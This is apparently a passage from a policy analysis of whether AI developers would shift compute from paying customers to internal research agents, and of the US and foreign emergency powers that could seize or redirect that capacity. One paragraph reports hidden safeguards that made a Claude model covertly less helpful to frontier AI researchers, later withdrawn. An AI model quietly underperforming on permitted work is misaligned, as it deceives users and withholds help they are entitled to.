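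SB 53 also makes developers follow their own published frameworks. This could matter to Anthropic, whose safety policy adds requirements once AI dramatically accelerates progress. If a redirection pushed the company past that point, and the requirements were part of its framework under the law, California could penalise it for ignoring them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

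The EU's AI Act applies less directly to internal research. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and development on a model before release. Its preamble extends the duties to some internal uses, such as those essential to a product the company sells to others. A developer that used a released model for its research agents would already have to assess and reduce that model's systemic risks, but one that used an unreleased model might not.

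The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 training operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta has refused to, asks companies to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission might therefore know about a powerful new model before its release. Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to report that it has moved chips from serving customers to running the AI agents that are building its next model.

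## When would it pay a developer to stop serving customers?

A developer that is legally free to withdraw from its customers still has to decide whether the research is worth more than the sales. It should move a chip to research when:

expected value in research > sales today + later sales lost if customers leave + value of the customers' data

The cost of the chip doesn't affect the decision, because the developer pays the same rent whether it uses the chip to serve customers or to do research. The developer can measure today's sales quite precisely, but it has to guess at everything else.

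### What a chip earns from customers

Forlini calculated that Anthropic earned a little over $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, based on revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion. In the third quarter, when Anthropic rented a lot of expensive short-term capacity, the figure fell to about $1.70.

Both figures count all compute, including compute used for research. In the first half of 2026, about $2.4 billion of serving compute supported $16.3 billion of revenue, so Anthropic would give up roughly $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of compute it took from an average customer.

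The price of redirecting compute from customers to research has risen quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives revenue of $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025, when serving customers took about $1.0 billion of compute. At that time, moving a dollar of compute to research cost about $1.20 in lost sales.

A developer that wants more chips for research should therefore usually rent them. Even at five times the normal price, rented chips would cost less than the sales lost by taking chips from average customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid extra for capacity and kept serving its customers. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, although Rijo reports that $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations also contributed. Taking chips from customers makes more sense when no supplier can rent out enough chips in time.

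### Why small moves come first

Some serving capacity earns far less than the average. A chip earns nothing while it sits idle at night, and a customer who would leave over a small price rise is worth less than a company whose engineers run agents all day. A developer would redirect the least valuable capacity first, so each additional chip would cost it more than the one before.

Each extra chip also helps researchers less as research compute grows. If research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7, as Douglas's guess implied, an extra chip adds 19 percent less speed once research compute has doubled.

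The developer should move chips from customers to research until the next chip would be worth the same in either use. Moving all of them makes sense only if even the chips serving its best customers would be worth more in research. Smaller moves are also easier to reverse, and they let the developer learn how much the extra research is worth before many customers have left.

A developer that already divides its chips well between customers and research has no reason to move any until something changes, such as its agents becoming much better at research or customer demand falling. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. Research is a partial hedge, because the developer can use unsold chips for it without losing sales, but it must still pay for the chips.

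### How long the cash would last

Parekh reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its third-quarter compute bill was $9.9 billion, or about $40 billion a year. With no revenue at all, the money would pay for compute for:

$131.7 billion ÷ $40 billion a year = about 3.3 years

That assumes the bill stops growing. If it kept growing fourfold a year, total spending after T years would be:

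$40 billion × (4^T − 1) ÷ ln 4

This reaches $131.7 billion after about 15 months.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's total operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion. Subtracting compute and the donation charges, which used no cash, leaves about $5.7 billion in other expenses. If Anthropic paid all of that in cash, its money would last about 2.1 years if spending stayed constant, or one year if every cost grew fourfold. The money would actually last somewhat longer in both cases, because part of the $5.7 billion is pay in shares.

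The calculation also leaves out money from borrowing and share sales. Anthropic has a credit line, and in November it sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a late version of its prospectus, covers an offering of 825 million shares, and *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) gives a price of $83 each. That comes to about $68 billion, but some of it went to existing shareholders who sold shares in the offering.

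A thirty-day shutdown would cost Anthropic about $5.7 billion in sales, equal to 4 percent of its cash at the end of June. A permanent withdrawal would be much harder to finance, because the company would soon have to either raise more money without any sales or stop expanding its fleet.

### Cheaper ways to free chips

A developer can free capacity in several ways without closing its service. The gains below assume that serving customers takes 27 percent of the developer's compute, as it probably did at Anthropic in early 2026.

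Developers can use serving chips that sit idle at night for research without losing sales. If 40 percent of serving chip time is idle, using all of it for research would raise development compute by almost 15 percent. The work has to be easy to pause, as small experiments and reinforcement learning attempts are. Developers have probably made some of this gain already, since Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours.

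**Free users** bring in little money directly, but some later start paying, and their requests provide useful data. Cutting them off would free little compute for a company like Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, but could free more for OpenAI. If the $0.53 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft under sales and marketing in 2025 was the cost of serving free users, dropping them would have added 5 percent to its development compute. OpenAI could get part of that gain by giving free users a smaller model or lower limits, and most of them would probably stay.

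Raising prices drives away the customers who value the service least, while those who remain pay more. If a 10 percent increase cuts use by 10 percent, revenue falls by only 1 percent and development compute grows by almost 4 percent. If rivals offer a close substitute and the same increase cuts use by 30 percent, revenue falls by 23 percent and development compute grows by 11 percent.

Prices have recently been falling. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A developer trying to free chips for research would have raised prices.

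**Slower service** lets each chip answer more requests at once. If a developer could serve everyone with a fifth fewer chips this way, its development compute would grow by about 7 percent. Unlike a price rise, slower service brings in no extra money. It also affects the best customers most. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) notes that the heaviest business users of Claude Code spend about 20 times as much as business customers who don't use it. An agent may call the model hundreds of times in a row, so small delays add up. Competitors also respond quickly. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios.

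**Keeping the newest model internal** could cost the most. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Many customers would accept an older model for a while, unless a competitor had a better one. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 to 47 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the drop largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though seasonal demand may also explain part of it.

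Holding back a model, as with the delay to Astra, frees few chips but gives the developer's researchers a tool that competitors lack. Anthropic tried to get part of that benefit without giving up sales. In June 2026, it added hidden safeguards to Claude Fable 5 that made the model less helpful to people developing frontier language models. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but it backed down after researchers protested, as Willison describes.

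The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued instead that if the leading developer wants to slow AI's self-improvement, it should let everyone except itself use its best model for frontier research. That would remove the research advantage that would make switching capacity from customers to internal research worth its cost.

### When a lead would be worth the cost

A developer has the strongest reason to stop serving customers entirely when it is in a close race and a short burst of research could give it a decisive lead. A developer whose agents were the first to improve themselves without much human help might stay ahead permanently. It could then win back its customers with a far better product.

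As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion, the middle of the $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion range that Parekh reports some investors were discussing before the listing. Suppose also that a thirty-day shutdown made it permanently lose a tenth of its customers and a tenth of that value. The loss would be $160 billion, plus $5.7 billion in sales. If a decisive lead would double the company's value, the shutdown would have to raise the chance of getting one by about 10 percentage points to break even.

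Almost all of the cost of stopping service comes from customers who never return, rather than from sales lost during the pause, so a developer with loyal customers could take the risk more easily.

Thirty days of research at 1.2 to 2 times the usual speed produce 6 to 30 extra days of progress. Six extra days would rarely change the odds by 10 percentage points, but thirty might if two developers were almost level and the lead then grew by itself. Whether it grew would depend on how quickly discoveries get harder.

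A rival's progress could also reduce how much a developer would lose by dropping its customers. If OpenAI were about to release a model that would take most of Anthropic's customers anyway, Anthropic would lose little by dropping them a few weeks early. If both companies reasoned this way, each might stop serving customers because it expected the other to, even if both would have preferred to continue.

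### "Closing the loop"

This calculation would change most if agents became capable enough to build and train models themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this possible future as "closing the loop". Today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Mowshowitz reads closing the loop as Anthropic's core business plan, and adds that the prospectus claims Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

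If that reading is right, Anthropic already has a commercial reason to favour research over sales. Once agents needed little supervision, each extra chip would also be worth more in research.

But the plan also relies on customers. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown explained how the company looks for "compute multipliers", ways to train an equally good model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have taken 100 units of compute to train takes 25. Brown expects Claude eventually to find such multipliers by itself.

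A multiplier is worth more when it applies to more chips. At the third-quarter rate of spending, a method that cut Anthropic's total compute bill by a tenth would save $4 billion a year, or $8 billion if the bill doubled. Revenue from customers helps pay for the larger fleet, so giving up customers would eventually make each discovery less valuable.

A multiplier of 1.37 would also increase Anthropic's effective training compute as much as redirecting all the chips that served customers in early 2026 would have. A company that expected to find several such multipliers would have little reason to sacrifice its business for a gain equal to one of them.

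### What rivals and investors would do

Hobart argues that industries needing a lot of capital tend to support several large companies selling similar things, as cloud computing does, and he expects AI to work the same way. His argument suggests that if a developer stopped serving customers for a month, they would easily switch to companies already able to serve them.

Those customers are worth much more than their current bills. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from September 2025 were, on average, spending about nine times as much by September 2026. That growth can't continue for long, but a developer that loses a customer early in it loses a lot of future revenue to a competitor.

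A developer that stopped serving customers for longer could end up with less research compute than if it had kept them. If losing every customer in early 2026 had stopped Anthropic's fleet from growing, the company would have been worse off within three months and further behind every month after that.

Investors have limited power to stop a developer from moving capacity from customers to internal research. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust chooses most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money, which matters to a company that has to pay for rapid growth.

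Anthropic has asked its investors to be patient, warning of investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). But investors may tolerate heavy spending only while they expect sales to follow. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) expects the share of Anthropic's compute that earns revenue to rise, whereas redirection would lower it. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that the listing would force Anthropic to choose between funding new research, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for shareholders.

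### Google's advantage

Google could survive a switch much longer than a developer that rents its chips, because its other businesses would keep bringing in money. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. That is two and a half times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at the third-quarter rate.

Google has other uses for its money, though. Axios puts the large cloud companies' planned investment in AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Hobart says Google's shares fell because investors thought it was spending too aggressively. Removing Gemini from Google's search engine might also damage the advertising business that would be paying for the switch. Taking chips from the Gemini app would be safer.

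Because Google has a cloud business, it could also use chips for its own research instead of renting them to Anthropic. It would lose the rent but slow down a competitor. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider couldn't do the same to Google. Google's contracts and its stake in Anthropic limit how many chips it could redirect, but it could still give newly built TPUs to its own researchers first.

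## Could a government take the capacity in an emergency?

The United States government could probably require companies to fill its orders for AI services and rented chips before those of other customers. It has a weaker legal basis for making a company move chips from serving customers to research, and it has no general power to seize them. As of early December 2026, its main tool, the Defense Production Act of 1950, was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed it.

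### Rated orders and allocations

Title I of the Act lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of all others. It also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Departments exercise these powers for the President, and the Department of Commerce is responsible for computing.

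To get priority under the Defense Production Act, a federal agency or one of its contractors places a rated order, which is an ordinary purchase order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defence. Suppliers must fill orders rated DX before those rated DO, and both before any unrated order. They normally have 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order, but in some emergencies they have only six hours. They can't charge the government more than other customers. If a rated order forces a company to break private contracts, the Act protects it from claims for damages.

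The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, but allocations are rare. Commerce's rules describe three kinds of allocation. A set-aside reserves capacity for future rated orders, an allotment limits how much of something a programme may use, and a directive orders a company to take or stop an action. Under these rules, a directive can divert a facility from one purpose to another. This is the closest thing in US law to a power to redirect an inference fleet.

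To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must make extra findings that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious hardship. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for civilian distribution. An agency buying priority access to a model wouldn't need them, but a government that closed commercial AI to the public might need them if computing counts as a material.

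### Does the Act reach AI?

Courts have not settled whether the Act covers cloud computing or AI models. Its text favours the government for an ordinary purchase of cloud capacity, because "facilities" includes most buildings and "services" includes work needed for national defence programmes. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already sell cloud services to the Defense Department under contracts from 2022 worth up to $9 billion. A rating would change when the department got its servers but would not change what the companies sold.

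Orders for models are harder to enforce. A supplier may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. It may also reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. Anthropic sells access to Claude to almost anyone, so it would struggle to refuse an order for access. But a government trying to speed up AI research would want an unreleased model, a copy of a model's parameters (its weights), and a month of its researchers' work, and Anthropic could argue that it has never sold any of these.

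The government could then try an allocation directive, since the Act lets the President allocate on whatever conditions seem necessary. A developer would probably argue that the Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance, and that the Act, a 1950 law about allocating materials, doesn't clearly permit closing the country's main chatbots.

### An Act about to expire

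Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. A defence bill then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and a clause in a stopgap funding bill extended it again to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the stopgap bill 370 to 48 on September 1, and it became law the next day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). In late November, Congress still had to agree on full-year funding or another stopgap (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

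If the Act lapsed, the government would lose its power to issue new rated orders and allocations. The protection from damages would survive because that section has no expiry date. The section on voluntary agreements, which lets companies cooperate on defence needs with some protection from antitrust law, would also survive. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June memorandum on munitions in which Trump found "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". That wording comes from the section on voluntary agreements. Developers willing to pool their chips could use that section too.

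A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also bar the government from controlling civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days (US House of Representatives, 2026). A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Neither limit would do much to prevent a thirty-day redirection, since presidents have wide discretion to declare a national emergency and thirty days is well under a year.

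### Ordering, directing and seizing

| Action | What the government gets | US legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a service | Model access or cloud servers ahead of other customers | Rated order | Covers only what the company already sells |
| Direct capacity | Chips working on a purpose it chooses, with the owner still running them | Allocation directive | Rarely used, and untested for computing |
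| Seize property | Control of buildings, chips or weights | No general power | The steel seizure case |

The original Act also allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. The most important case on seizure began on April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills for the government, and engineers would presumably have to do the same in a seized data centre.

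In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Truman's seizure of the steel mills was illegal because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. In a concurrence that courts still use as a guide, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized data centres today would be in a weak legal position, because Congress once granted a power to requisition property and then let it lapse.

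The Military Selective Service Act still contains an older seizure power. If a company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces, the President can take over its plant. A data centre would be hard to describe as a plant that makes articles, and a general research project would not be solely for the armed forces.

Courts can also be too slow to stop a short seizure. Truman held the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. A government that took a fleet for thirty days might finish the research and return the fleet before a final judgment.

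### Other emergency powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close wire communication facilities, or put them under government control, after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Wire communication means sending signals along a cable, and includes the equipment and services incidental to that. A data centre's network links fit this definition well, but the chips that compute a chatbot's answers don't. The President could perhaps use the section to cut customers off from a chatbot, but would not gain a clear right to use the chips left idle.

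The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to foreign threats and to property in which foreigners have an interest. A president might use it to stop American developers from serving customers in certain countries. That would free some of the chips used for serving, but the developer would still decide what to do with them. The law lets the president confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only if the property belongs to foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

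Federal law also lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and pay the owner afterwards. That would protect the government from an infringement claim if it already had a developer's code. The law wouldn't require the developer to hand over secret code or weights.

### Who would pay

A government that uses rated orders pays the supplier's normal price, so the cost depends on what it orders. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on compute to serve its models, so buying all of Anthropic's output would cost far more than renting the same chips from cloud companies.

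Even the cheaper option needs money from Congress. The stopgap law generally bars the Defense Department from starting projects that weren't funded in fiscal 2026, so a large new research effort would need an exception or a new appropriation.

The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation for any property it took. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which had no other plant from which to serve its customers. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that compensation had to cover any lasting loss in the value of the laundry's customer base, as well as rent for the building. A developer that lost its service for a month could make the same argument, and its claim might be far larger than the rent for its chips.

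The AI provider's customers would have a weaker claim to compensation than the provider itself. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken a steel company's entire output during the First World War, which prevented the company from fulfilling a valuable contract with Omnia. The Supreme Court awarded Omnia nothing because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

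### The pandemic and the AI reporting rules

The first Trump administration used both Title I powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. On March 27, 2020, Trump told the health department to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them with a partner. Twelve days later, the department signed a $489 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, due by the end of August. In April, the emergency agency FEMA used the allocation power to keep masks, gloves and respirators in the country unless it approved their export.

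These cases support using the Act to buy scarce goods and keep them from other buyers. They don't establish that a government can make a company do its own research differently. Also, much of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is private, whereas a factory can make ventilators from a published design.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a different part of the Act, the power to gather information. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their security measures and safety tests, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. It did not make anyone give up computing power. Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Similar reports could help a government that wanted to redirect capacity,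 because it would first have to know where the chips were and what they were being used for.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to use the Act to override Anthropic's restrictions on its AI model, Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

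At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

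The department never invoked the Act, so no court ruled on whether it could have. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence. Its policy for the military had always contained the two restrictions, so it could have called them regular terms of sale. Hegseth had also told the company that the department had many other vendors, which would have made it harder for the department to argue that Claude was essential.

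The lawsuits were about the designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that Hegseth had used two statutes, which is why two courts heard the dispute. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on March 26 and struck it down on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but rejected the company's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She noted that using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

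The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed about the other designation. In April, the court refused to suspend it, saying judges should be reluctant to manage "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

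Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

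The department was trying to change the terms on which it used a model, not to take chips from customers, but the case gives some idea of how a dispute over capacity might go. The first injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, and the appeals court took almost seven months to reach its judgment. Anthropic says the designations cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A government that can threaten losses on that scale might get priority access from a developer without using formal emergency powers.

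### China, Britain and the European Union

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, adopted in 2010, is much broader than any current US power. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can approve mobilisation if the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. The authorities can then requisition civilian facilities and materials when reserves fall short, and organisations and individuals must comply. The state must return what it can and compensate owners for losses. It can also impose special controls on industries including telecommunications and information networks.

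The law covers people as well as property. It can require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, with some exemptions, although it describes this service mainly as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and helping to keep order. The Chinese government would have a clearer legal route to a developer's chips, code and engineers than the American government would. It would still need to declare a mobilisation, which rivals would notice, and in practice it might just ask the developer to cooperate without using the law.

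Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property, "with or without compensation". The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate to the threat. They end after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after thirty days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Wanting to win an AI race probably wouldn't meet the test by itself. Britain also has few of the chips that serve frontier models.

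The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act gives the European Commission a milder version of the rated order. In a declared emergency, the Commission can ask a company to prioritize supplying crisis-relevant goods. The company may decline, but if it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts. This power covers goods, so it fits cloud computing poorly. Member states have stronger powers. French law, for example, lets the government requisition people, goods and services when a current or foreseeable threat endangers activities essential to the nation.

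### Plans for a state-led project

Some proposals would involve the government long before an emergency. In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people at all cognitive tasks. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a DX rating for the goods the programme needed, which would put it ahead of commercial buyers for new chips and equipment. The Commission didn't propose taking capacity from existing customers.

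Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading developers joining more or less voluntarily. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the government instead uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five trailing developers' most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. By the rule of thumb based on Douglas's guess, 2.5 times the compute would make OpenBrain's research about 1.9 times as fast. But the Act no longer allows forced sales, so the government would need the companies' agreement or a new law.

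Existing public projects mostly build capacity instead of taking it. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform for scientific AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Together they have about 0.3 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

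A government could also reserve commercial capacity in advance. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies and get access to government business in return. The Defense Department last activated it in 2021, when it used 18 airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. A similar deal for chips could settle prices, customer exemptions and security rules beforehand and would avoid most of the legal uncertainty about compulsion.

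### What the state would gain

Cloud companies may be the easiest target because they own the hardware. The five largest owners held roughly 11 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A tenth of their share would be about as large as Anthropic's entire fleet. The government could send rated orders to a few companies that already work for it, without asking OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers might then lose serving capacity because their suppliers would have to fill the government's orders first.

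Chips alone would be much less useful to the government than to a developer. The government could use them to run publicly available models or do scientific computing, but it would lack the weights of the best models, the training code and the records of past experiments. It already has some access to frontier models, since defence agencies use versions of Claude on Anthropic's partners' platforms. The court found that Anthropic has no back-door access to these models once they are deployed. If its contracts allowed, the government could run more copies on the extra chips and use those copies as research agents. Without the developer's code and data, though, the agents would have to rebuild much of the developer's research before improving on it.

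The government would also need the developers' researchers, but a rated order can't force anyone to work, because the Act excludes employment contracts. The Act does provide for a pool of industry executives who would volunteer to join the government in an emergency. Researchers who objected could resign. The government would gain most by using its powers to supply the chips to a developer willing to run the project.

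That arrangement could give one developer far more compute than it could free by dropping its own customers. The five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seven times as many as OpenAI used for development, which was half its fleet. By the same rule of thumb, giving them all to one research programme would make it nearly four times as fast as OpenAI's. The country would gain much less, because the project would take chips that were already doing research at the other four companies. The country would also lose the variety of separate teams trying different ideas.

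### What civilians would lose

Customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI a combined total of about $9 billion a month, based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's August revenue. The services are worth at least that much to the people who buy them, and free users would also lose something if the government took the capacity. Programmers who rely on coding agents would slow down. Businesses that use models to answer customers or process documents would need substitutes, which might not be available if the government took chips from all the large suppliers at once.

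A complete takeover would also interrupt defence work. Military contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government and use it to make other products, so they would need an exemption, as would hospitals and companies defending networks against attack. The government could reduce the damage by first taking idle chips, new capacity not yet in use, and slower work such as overnight batches. Cloud companies are well placed to find that spare capacity because they can draw on many customers' sites, whereas an order to a single developer would affect its paying customers much sooner.
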